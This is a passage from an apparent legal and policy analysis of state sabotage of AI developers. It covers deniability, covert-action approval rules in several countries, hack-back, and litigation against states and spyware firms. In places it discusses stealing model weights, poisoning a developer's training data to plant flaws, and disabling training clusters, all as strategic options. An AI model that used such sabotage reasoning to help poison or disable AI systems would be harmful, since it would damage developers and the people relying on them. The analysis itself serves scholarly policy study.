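Stuxnet infected about a hundred computers for every centrifuge it destroyed. The American security company Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers in more than 150 countries by late September 2010, roughly 60 per cent of them in Iran. Nobody has documented physical damage at another plant, and the makers had set the malware to stop spreading after a date in June 2012. But the owners of infected computers elsewhere still had to find and remove it.

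Stuxnet was carefully engineered, but it is not a precedent for a lawful countermeasure, because destroying centrifuges is probably a use of force and is irreversible. Its precision also did not prevent a broad response. According to Dawn, Iran later attacked American banks and the Saudi oil company Aramco, erasing data on tens of thousands of computers.

A shared cluster would be harder to attack this precisely, because the same chips can run a stolen model in the morning and analyse hospital scans in the afternoon. State B's malware could search for files that match the stolen weights, but the laboratory could prevent an exact match by training the model slightly further, which would change the weights. An attack on the cooling would be even less precise, because it would overheat the chips the hospitals were using along with the laboratory's.

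## What deniability does to legality and to accountability

A state that sabotages a developer has to decide whether to hide the whole operation or only its own part in it. A clandestine operation is meant to go unnoticed, while a covert operation may have visible effects but hides its sponsor. NDU Press (2019), the publisher of the US military's National Defense University, notes that many people confuse the two.

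In the United States, Congress has defined covert action as activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad in which the government intends its role not to be "apparent or acknowledged publicly" (DeVine, 2022, *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*). The definition excludes activities that mainly collect intelligence, so American officials would probably treat copying model weights as clandestine collection and disabling a computing cluster as covert action. The two categories have different approval rules.

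State A can hope that nobody ever notices a theft of weights, but customers will notice a traffic flood at once. Data poisoning starts out clandestine and becomes covert if the developer discovers that someone planted the flaw. State A cannot hide burnt-out chips, though it may be able to make the damage look like the result of a faulty cooling system.

### Whether secrecy changes the law

Secrecy does not change whether an act is lawful. A state that breaches an obligation is responsible even if nobody finds out. Alexandra Perina, a former State Department lawyer, points out in *Black Holes and Open Secrets* (2015) that governments often have legitimate diplomatic and strategic reasons to hide what they do.

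*Intelligence Agencies and International Law* (Deeks, 2016) reports that states have historically treated legal limits on their conduct abroad as inapplicable to intelligence operations, and have chosen targets according to their national security interests. That history gives some support to the view that espionage is lawful, but it does little to justify sabotage. *Pragmatism and Principle* argues that international law is much less neutral about states that exercise physical power on foreign territory, even secretly. Burning out a computing cluster therefore needs the same justification whether soldiers or intelligence officers do it.

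A state that hides its sponsorship cannot offer that justification. For example, if State A poisons a developer's data because it believes the next model will be uncontrollable, it might have an arguable plea of necessity, but it cannot make that plea while denying involvement.

Secret operations are also weak evidence of customary law. The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) counts a state's conduct as practice only if other states know about it, although the public need not. An undetected theft of model weights therefore doesn't count. If State B detects the theft, it knows what State A did but not whether State A thinks it had a legal right to do it. A state's failure to act can also count as practice, but only if it is deliberate, which further limits what anyone can infer from governments' silence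 about intrusions.

Perina thinks that breaking a rule covertly may harm it less than breaking it openly, because a covert breach sets no precedent. But if everyone knows about the breaches and nobody admits to them, other states may start to doubt that the rule binds anyone. A government that keeps its operations secret, even though it believes they are lawful, also leaves others to shape the law. Ney could defend the American view of remote intrusions in a speech, but he could not have cited a real secret intrusion without admitting to it.

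### How planners and analysts judge deniability

Interface's *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025) defines plausible deniability as the ability to maintain credible doubt about a state's involvement. It argues that cyber operators rarely try to meet every standard of responsible behaviour but do weigh political costs and the risk of retaliation. If they overestimate deniability, they may therefore approve operations they would otherwise reject.

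An operation is much harder to keep secret when more people know about it. Suppose that each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing it in any year, independently of the others. The chance that *n* people keep the secret for *t* years is 0.999<sup>*nt*</sup>. For 100 people, the size of a level 4 operation on RAND's scale, the chance over five years is about 61 per cent. For the 1,000 people of a level 5 operation, it is less than 1 per cent. The leak rate is invented, and many specialists would not know what their work was for. Leaks are also not independent, because one person with access to an agency's files can expose many operations at once, as the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden did in 2013. Hiring a contractor or a criminal gang distances the state from the operation somewhat, but it also adds people who could reveal it.

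Reusing malware or servers can expose State A's old operations along with the new one. New tools avoid this but cost more, and tools that any criminal can buy may not get past a well-defended developer.

Analysts then ask who could have carried out the operation. A denial is less credible if only three or four states had the skill than if many groups did. AI has made this test less reliable.

They also ask who benefits, which is a useful question but a poor basis for an accusation. If fire destroyed China's best training cluster, many people would suspect the United States before anyone had examined the logs. A third state that wanted the two countries to quarrel would benefit from that suspicion.

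*Grey is the new black* (Cormac and Aldrich, 2018) describes how British officials in the 1960s distinguished "untraceable" operations from merely "deniable" ones. Britain's role in an untraceable operation would "at best" go unsuspected and "at worst" remain unproved. In a deniable operation, there might be good evidence against Britain, but it would still be politically feasible for ministers to deny involvement in Parliament or at the United Nations.

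State A could indefinitely deny an operation that only slows a developer down, but one that starts a fire may be much harder to deny. Interface observes that governments cannot easily play down a visible explosion or industrial failure to their own citizens, who will expect a response. Attacking a cluster's cooling therefore carries a higher political risk than copying the weights, even if investigators have equally little evidence in both cases.

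### Denials that few people believe

Cormac and Aldrich argue that plausible deniability was largely a myth even during the Cold War. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, American newspapers reported that the CIA was training Cuban exiles, and some "secret armies" had as many as 40,000 people. Operations that stayed secret would weaken this argument, but nobody can count them. The known cases still show that governments often continue operations they cannot plausibly deny. An E-International Relations essay argues that private investigators using public data have since made Russia's denials largely implausible too.

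Governments may have good reasons to keep denying an operation that everyone knows about. The operation can show resolve, while the refusal to admit it gives both sides room to avoid escalation. In 2007 Israel bombed a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria without acknowledging the strike. According to Cormac and Aldrich, Israel also wanted to deter Iran, which would work only if nobody believed its denials. In February 2018 dozens of Russians died fighting American-backed forces in Syria, and Cormac and Aldrich say the lack of official acknowledgement helped defuse the crisis.

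Domestic politics offers another explanation. *A narrative approach to analysis of covert action* (Duffield, 2024) argues that covert action serves the stories about security threats that matter to the audiences a government depends on for power. President Kennedy's approval rating rose to 82 per cent after the Bay of Pigs invasion, even though it failed.

When governments avoid a crisis by pretending not to know who was responsible for an attack, a private developer may be left with the loss. If State A disables a developer's training cluster and State B decides that accusing State A would be too dangerous, the developer loses its equipment and has no government to press its claim. State B's silence may be sensible, but it also helps State A avoid responsibility.

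The main objection to relying on open secrets is that the target may misunderstand them. Cormac and Aldrich accept that a covert operation sends a message only if the target can see and understand it. In the 1960s British special forces raided Indonesian positions partly to deter further attacks, but the Indonesian army's communications were so poor that the raids did not have the intended effect. Cormac and Aldrich also warn that ambiguity can bring a short-term advantage but later raise tension and the risk of conflict.

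Deniability is a particular problem for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which depends on rivals understanding the threat of sabotage. Chips and cooling systems also fail on their own. A developer that blames sabotage on poor maintenance will repair the cluster and carry on without learning that a rival objects to its project. If it mistakes an ordinary failure for sabotage, its government may retaliate against a state that did nothing.

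A government can also misread why an intruder is there. Officers who enter a cluster to see what a developer is training may leave the same traces as officers preparing to destroy the cluster. Engelsberg Ideas' *Mirrors and myths* argues that such interpretations shape covert competition, and notes that China accused the West of stoking protests in Hong Kong. A government that already expects foreign plots is more likely to assume the worst about an unexplained intrusion.

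State A could reduce the risk by privately telling State B what it did and why. This would keep some of the diplomatic benefit of secrecy, but State B could publish the message as evidence against State A.

### The National Time Service Center accusation

On 19 October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of hacking the National Time Service Center, which generates and distributes China's standard time. According to Associated Press' *China says the U.S. used dozens of ‘special cyberattack weapons’* (2025), the ministry said the NSA had exploited flaws in the messaging service of a foreign phone brand to steal information from staff phones in 2022. It also said the NSA had used 42 "special cyberattack weapons" against the centre's networks and tried to enter an important timing system in 2023 and 2024.

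The centre serves banks, power companies and the military, among others. The ministry warned that damage to the centre's facilities could have disrupted communications, finance and electricity. Potential disruption would not be enough to establish a violation on an effects view of sovereignty, but entering the networks would be enough on the African Union's access view.

The ministry said it had evidence but published none of it, so it gave other investigators no malware samples or technical indicators to check, according to Nextgov/FCW's *China accuses NSA of multi-year hack targeting its national time systems*. The NSA said it "does not confirm nor deny" media allegations about its operations, and the American embassy replied by calling China the most active and persistent cyber threat to the United States.

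The NSA's answer is not an admission. If the agency denied only false accusations, declining to comment on the others would confirm them, so it has reason to answer every accusation the same way. Snowden's documents showed that the NSA had earlier infiltrated the networks of Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company, which makes this accusation believable but does not prove it.

As a result, outsiders cannot test either government's position. China has not given them what they need to verify the intrusion. If the intrusion happened, the United States cannot argue that it was lawful espionage without giving up its refusal to comment. The same could easily happen after a theft of model weights, especially if the thieves got in through an engineer's phone.

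### Operations that states have acknowledged

In 2006 Tony Blair told reporters that his government never commented on intelligence matters "except when we want to, obviously". Governments have likewise chosen to acknowledge some cyber operations. *Coercive Measures in Response to Malicious Cyber Activities* (Martynova, 2025), a dissertation from a Moscow university, lists several. The United States has acknowledged Glowing Symphony, its 2016 operation against Islamic State, and in 2020 Australia announced offensive operations against cybercriminals abroad.

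Ukraine's military intelligence agency went further and, from October 2023, claimed at least five attacks, including ones on Russia's tax service and on IPL Consulting, a Russian company that develops technology for managing industrial processes. In August 2024 it said it had attacked an internet provider in Snezhinsk, a Russian city where a research institute develops nuclear warheads. Martynova considers such open claims of destructive attacks on nuclear and civilian infrastructure unprecedented.

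A claim of responsibility is not proof, because a government at war has reason to exaggerate. Martynova thinks the Ukrainian statements, and a similar Iranian one about Israeli air defences, were probably meant mostly to influence public opinion, but finds the IPL Consulting claim the most plausible of the Ukrainian ones. A false claim can still have legal consequences. If an intelligence agency takes credit for an operation carried out by independent hackers, its government may become responsible by acknowledging and adopting their conduct.

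Lawyers can question a state about the legality of an attack only if the state acknowledges it. Once Ukraine says that it attacked IPL Consulting, they can ask whether the company's systems made an effective contribution to Russian military action and what civilian harm Ukraine expected.

We can learn little from these examples about how a government would justify sabotaging a developer in peacetime. The United States was already openly fighting Islamic State, Australia was acting against criminals, and Ukraine was defending itself against an invasion. None of them had to explain an attack on a company in a country it was at peace with.

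### Secret countermeasures and unreported self-defence

The duty to announce countermeasures in advance is awkward for a state that plans to respond by hacking. *Countermeasures* lists Austria, the Czech Republic and Denmark among the governments that would relax the duty in some cases. Israeli deputy attorney general Schöndorf (2020) argued in *Israel’s perspective on Key Legal and Practical Issues* that prior notice suits trade disputes better, because there it gives the other state a chance to reconsider without letting it frustrate the planned response.

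These are good reasons to keep quiet beforehand, but they do not justify a denial afterwards. Suppose State B locks State A's laboratory out of its cluster in response to a theft of weights. State B can keep its evidence secret, as Dias notes. But as the injured state, it has the burden of proving that its countermeasure met the legal conditions, and it cannot do that in court while denying that it carried out the lockout.

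Governments also cannot use the law of countermeasures to excuse secret preparations. Austria says that a state cannot justify planting a "logic bomb" (malware that waits for a signal or a date) in another state's networks as a countermeasure if that other state has not yet done anything wrong. A government that wanted to be able to disable a rival's cluster at short notice would need another legal basis for getting inside it beforehand.

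Self-defence allows even less room for secrecy. Article 51 of the UN Charter requires states to report measures taken in self-defence to the Security Council immediately. Failing to report does not by itself defeat a claim of self-defence, but in *Nicaragua* the International Court of Justice treated the absence of an American report as a sign that the United States might not have believed its own claim. The case also concerned covert action, including the secret mining of Nicaragua's harbours.

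Reporting can do a state serious political damage. The Security Council condemned Israel's 1981 strike on the Osirak reactor, which Israel openly defended as self-defence, but never condemned its 2007 strike on Syria, which Israel did not acknowledge until 2018. Secrecy was probably not the only reason, because Syria denied building a reactor and had little wish to draw attention to the site. But Israel's silence also makes the 2007 strike poor evidence of a right to destroy dangerous facilities before anyone uses them, which is the right a government would need if it wanted to bomb a rival's AI cluster.

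## Domestic law on who may order an operation and what a company can do

A government usually needs legal authority at home even for an operation it hides from other states. Suppose an American officer disables a training cluster in Hangzhou over the internet. With the right approval, the officer commits no crime under American law, but the act is still a crime in China, and international lawyers may disagree about whether the United States has broken international law.

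### American covert action

The president must personally approve covert action. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, section 3093 of title 50, requires a written "finding" that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The finding must name each agency that will take a significant part and specify whether third parties will be used. In an emergency, the president can decide first and put the finding in writing within 48 hours of the decision.

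The president must normally report the finding to the congressional intelligence committees before the action begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may tell only eight congressional leaders, or tell Congress later and explain the delay. The committees do not vote on the finding, but Congress can refuse to fund an activity. The Congressional Research Service (2019) confirms that these rules apply to cyber capabilities used in covert action.

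A finding may not authorise a breach of the Constitution or of any American statute. This rule does not cover customary international law, so it does not stop a president from ordering an operation that violates another state's sovereignty.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to enter or damage almost any computer connected to the internet without authorisation. As the Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* (2020) notes, the Act does not prohibit "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" by law enforcement and intelligence agencies. Without this exception, the ban on breaking American statutes would rule out most government hacking. The exception does not protect an officer who is tried in a Chinese court.

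### The military route

The armed forces can act without a finding. Section 394 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, directs the defense secretary to conduct cyber operations, "when appropriately authorized", to defend the United States and its allies, including in response to a foreign power's malicious cyber activity against a "United States person", which includes American companies. Cyber Command could therefore respond if a foreign power hacked Anthropic and stole model weights.

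Section 394 also classifies clandestine military cyber operations as traditional military activities, which are exempt from the definition of covert action. If the CIA secretly disables the cluster in Hangzhou, the president must sign a finding and normally tell the intelligence committees first. If Cyber Command does it, the president or the defense secretary can authorise it, and the defence committees hear about it afterwards in a quarterly briefing. If the operation is "sensitive", the Pentagon must also notify them in writing within 48 hours. The criteria for sensitivity include the risk of collateral effects, political retaliation or unintended detection, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises American statutes.

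An administration can therefore decide which committees learn of an operation, and when, partly by choosing who carries it out. The military route suits a response to theft better than it suits preventive sabotage, since a Chinese developer that is merely ahead has not attacked anyone. But by its terms, section 394 does not limit the secretary's other powers, and a government that feared superintelligence would surely call sabotage defensive.

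### Britain, Japan and China

Section 7 of Britain's Intelligence Services Act 1994 lets a minister authorise acts abroad by MI6, the foreign intelligence service, or GCHQ. The authorisation removes criminal and civil liability in the United Kingdom. It also covers an officer in Britain who interferes with equipment believed to be overseas. The minister must be satisfied that the act is necessary for one of the agency's functions and that its likely consequences are reasonable. Those functions include protecting Britain's economic well-being, so the Act does not clearly rule out stealing a foreign developer's model for economic reasons, even if doing so would break a commitment Britain made to the G20.

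The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 adds a stricter procedure for hacking to obtain information. Officers in Britain who want to hack a computer to read an engineer's messages generally need an equipment-interference warrant, which a minister issues and a senior judge must approve. These warrants are for gathering information, so a purely destructive operation abroad would apparently proceed under section 7 without a judge's prior approval. It seems odd that destroying an engineer's computing cluster would require less independent scrutiny than reading the engineer's messages.

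Japan passed its active cyberdefence legislation in May 2025 and is bringing it into force in stages. The police, and in the most serious cases the armed forces on the prime minister's order, may enter and neutralise computers used in an attack, including computers abroad. They normally need prior approval from an independent commission and must consult the foreign minister about overseas targets. Kurosaki points out that Japan is relying on the room its effects-based view of sovereignty leaves for such operations. The power is for stopping attacks, so it would not authorise officials to copy a rival's weights or slow its research.

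Much less is known about China. Its National Intelligence Law of 2017 allows intelligence bodies to use "necessary" means at home and abroad, but does not say who must approve a particular operation. The Communist Party's Central Military Commission commands the armed forces, which have had a separate Cyberspace Force since April 2024. Internal rules may well be detailed, but outsiders cannot tell whether stealing an American model would need approval from a provincial office or from Xi Jinping.

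| Route | Who authorises it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| American covert action | The president | Intelligence committees, normally told beforehand |
| American military cyber operation | The president or defense secretary | Defence committees, told afterwards |
| British act abroad under section 7 | A minister | Review afterwards by a judicial commissioner |
| British equipment interference | A minister | A judge's prior approval, except in emergencies |
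| Japanese neutralisation of an attacking computer | Police or, in grave cases, the prime minister | An independent commission, normally beforehand |
| Chinese operation | Not public | Not public |

None of these approvals binds the state where the operation takes effect, so China can charge American officers just as the United States charged Chinese ones in 2014. Kurosaki notes that indictments and sanctions penalize the perpetrators only after the theft. These measures also rest on each country's own law, so allies that take them in parallel have not jointly found a breach of international law.

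### What a state may do to a company at home

A government rarely needs to break into the systems of a developer on its own soil, because it can order the developer to hand over what it wants. American investigators can ask a judge for a search warrant if they have probable cause to believe they will find evidence of a crime. If they suspect that an engineer is working for China, they can apply to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one.

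Neither kind of order would permit the FBI to poison an American developer's training data. The US government would need a legal power to stop a domestic project it considered dangerous, and the developer could challenge the decision in court, whereas a foreign developer gets no hearing when an operation disables its cluster.

American law also restricts propaganda at home. Section 3093 forbids any covert action "intended to influence United States political processes, public opinion, policies, or media", so the CIA could not lawfully run in secret the electricity-price campaign that OpenAI attributed to Chinese operators. But the ban depends on intent, so a campaign to turn Indonesians against DeepSeek would not break it merely because some Americans read the posts. The ban also doesn't cover clandestine military operations in cyberspace, because they don't count as covert action. A separate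 law bars the Pentagon from spending money on propaganda within the United States unless Congress has authorised it. Neither rule protects foreign audiences, so neither prohibited the campaign against Sinovac's vaccine.

Officials may openly criticise a developer, but the First Amendment limits the pressure they can apply. The leading case is *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had offered to overlook unrelated violations at the insurer Lloyd's if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may try to persuade private companies but may not coerce them into punishing or suppressing someone else's speech. Courts look at the official's words and tone, whether the official has power over the listener, whether the listener perceived a threat and whether the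 official mentioned consequences.

Under that test, a White House adviser may say that a developer's chatbot is biased and that customers should avoid it, but may not tell the developer's cloud provider that an antitrust case will be dropped if the provider stops serving the developer because of what the chatbot says. Many conversations will fall between these two examples, and a company that depends on government contracts may take a mild remark as a threat. A company that wins on the principle may still recover no damages. In July 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

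### Weaker protection for foreigners

The same constitutional limits barely apply to foreign developers abroad. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment did not cover American agents' search of a Mexican man's homes in Mexico, because he lacked a sufficient connection to the United States. In 2020 it held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. A Chinese developer in Hangzhou therefore could not rely on *Vullo* if American officials pressed its suppliers to stop doing business with it.

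Surveillance law makes a similar distinction between Americans and foreigners abroad. Under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the government can collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American service providers without a separate court order for each person, because a court approves the general procedures instead. The government cannot use section 702 to target an American citizen who works for Anthropic, even on a trip to London, but it can target a British engineer who lives there.

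Foreign staff inside the United States have more protection than those abroad, because section 702 does not allow the government to target them there. The government can still get an individual order more easily against an engineer on a work visa than against a citizen or permanent resident, for whom it must usually show a link to criminal conduct. This matters because AI developers recruit many of their researchers from abroad.

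Foreign ownership can weaken a company's legal position even in the United States. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese parent to sell the app or see it banned. The court accepted the government's concern about China's access to users' data. A Chinese AI developer with an American subsidiary would probably face the same argument.

### What a developer may do after an attack

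A developer that finds foreign officers in its network may shut them out, preserve the evidence, report the intrusion and publish what it learned. It can let government investigators monitor an intruder's communications inside its systems, and it can ask its government to protest or impose sanctions. It can also go to court. In 2019 Microsoft used an American court order to take over 99 websites that an Iranian hacking group relied on.

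The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2020 that much hacking back, in which the victim breaks into the attacker's computers, appears to be illegal because the rules against hacking contain no general exception for victims. It also noted that federal courts had not settled the question. A developer that hacked back would probably also break the law of the country where the attacker's server is located.

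Supporters of hacking back say that victims could identify attackers, watch what they do next, and retrieve or destroy stolen files. Destroying files is appealing when model weights are stolen, because a developer that acted within hours might delete the thieves' only copy, though it would rarely know whether it had. The server holding the weights might belong to a hospital whose network the thieves had hijacked, and if State A's officers were using it, State A might mistake the developer's intrusion for an attack by State B.

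The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, introduced in 2017 and again in 2019, would have made it legal for companies to use certain technology to identify intruders and, generally after notifying the FBI, to enter an attacker's computer to gather evidence or disrupt a continuing intrusion. Congress did not pass it. A 2025 House bill would go further and revive letters of marque for use against foreign cybercriminals. Governments once gave these licences to private ships to attack their enemies.

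### The American contractor programme of August 2026

President Trump's memorandum of 12 August, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), opens a narrower route by setting up a programme in which vetted American companies may spy on foreign criminal groups or disrupt their systems. Two officials, from the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security, must approve each operation in writing. They may not approve one that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force. The departments may require a company to put up a bond of at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks its contract.

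The label "hack back" in *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to 'Hack Back'* (2026), an alert from the American law firm Cooley, overstates what victims gain. A developer still may not retaliate on its own authority, but it could pass what it knows to a participating company, which could then propose an operation to the government. Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) notes that the memorandum borrows its wording from the exception in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It is unclear whether the companies or officials will carry out the operations.

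The programme excludes groups that are part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under its direction. But officials must assume that a group is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. A contractor such as QTFY, which sold to Chinese agencies and to other customers, might therefore qualify as a criminal target even though the Justice Department calls it state-sponsored. China is unlikely to accept this distinction between criminal and state groups if an American company wipes servers in Nanjing.

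The written approval that protects the company under domestic law also makes its conduct much easier to attribute to the United States. Mayer Brown reaches this conclusion under American law, and the international rule on instructions and control supports it. The memorandum requires the programme to respect the country's international obligations, a requirement that section 3093 does not impose on covert action.

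DiMolfetta (2026), in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*, reports that in October the administration was still preparing to appoint the programme's leaders and had not settled how companies would be paid or protected. Bailey (2026), in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, doubts that executives of companies large enough to make a difference will accept such ill-defined risks. An AI developer with offices and customers abroad has more reason than most companies to stay out, since foreign prosecutors could reach its staff.

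### Why suits against foreign states fail

A developer might prefer to sue the state that stole from it. In the United States, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 blocks such suits unless an exception applies, and the exceptions are poorly suited to hacking cases.

In *Doe v. Ethiopia*, an American living in Maryland alleged that Ethiopia had infected his home computer with spyware, which recorded his internet calls and sent the recordings abroad. The Act has an exception to immunity for some wrongs that cause injury or property loss in the United States, but in 2017 a federal appeals court in Washington held that it applies only if the whole wrong takes place in the country. Ethiopia had formed its intention and directed the spying from abroad, so it kept its immunity. By that reasoning, State A keeps its immunity if its officers stay at home, but might lose it if they enter the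 developer's data centre.

Elliott Broidy, a Republican fundraiser, accused Qatar of hacking his emails and leaking them to journalists, which Qatar denied. A second appeals court held in 2020 that Qatar was immune. It found that the alleged spying was not commercial activity, for which states can be sued. It also found that the exception for injuries did not cover conduct involving a government's policy discretion, and that Broidy had identified no clear rule of international law that took such spying outside that discretion. The dispute over whether espionage is lawful therefore makes it harder for private victims to sue. If states agreed that stealing model weights violates sovereignty, a developer would have a better answer to the argument that the theft fell within a government's discretion.

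### Why contractors are more exposed

The companies that states hire have less protection. NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells its Pegasus spyware to governments. Meta's messaging service, WhatsApp, sued NSO in 2019 for using WhatsApp's systems to target about 1,400 people. NSO argued that it shared its government clients' immunity. Lawfare's *Unpacking WhatsApp’s Legal Triumph Over NSO Group* reports that an appeals court rejected that argument in 2021 and that the Supreme Court let the decision stand in January 2023.

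The trial court found NSO liable in late 2024 for breaking federal and California hacking laws and WhatsApp's terms of service. A jury awarded $167.3 million in punitive damages the next year. In October 2025 Judge Phyllis Hamilton cut that to $4 million and permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users (CyberScoop, *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*). NSO appealed against the liability ruling, the injunction and the damages (Knight Institute, *WhatsApp v. NSO Group*, 2026). The two sides were still arguing the appeal in August 2026 (MLex, *NSO pushes to vacate fee award to WhatsApp in US spyware litigation*, 2026).

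WhatsApp has since had trouble enforcing its victory. It told the court that it had found 23 new accounts with technical signs of NSO testing, and asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt. She refused on 16 October 2026. Smalley (2026), in *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, reports that WhatsApp had not produced clear and convincing evidence because it withheld details of its detection methods, fearing that spyware makers would learn from them. Apple dropped its case against NSO in 2024 for a similar reason. An AI developer trying to prove who stole its weights would face the same choice between winning in court and protecting its defences.

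A US court may decline to hear a foreign victim's case. Journalists at El Faro, a Salvadoran news outlet, sued NSO in California after at least 226 Pegasus attacks on their phones, arguing that the attacks had used compromised infrastructure there. A judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction on 30 September 2026, though it could still be revived (Smalley, 2026, *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus*). A developer in Paris or Seoul could meet the same obstacle if it sued a foreign contractor in California.

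Suing the contractor also does not hold the government that hired it to account. The Salvadoran journalists had asked the court to make NSO name the government that ordered the spying, but the court dismissed the case and they still have no answer.

### Proposals to open the courts

The Homeland and Cyber Threat Act, introduced in the House in 2019 and again in 2021, would create an exception to foreign states' immunity so that Americans could sue them over cyberattacks. A developer could then claim damages without waiting for its government to take up the case. Collecting the damages would be harder, because American law separately protects much of a foreign state's property from seizure.

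Other countries could also copy the exception. China's Foreign State Immunity Law, in force since January 2024, allows Chinese courts to give a foreign state less immunity if that state's courts do the same to China. If Anthropic could sue China in San Francisco for stealing its model weights, DeepSeek could sue the United States in Hangzhou over the attacks of January 2025.
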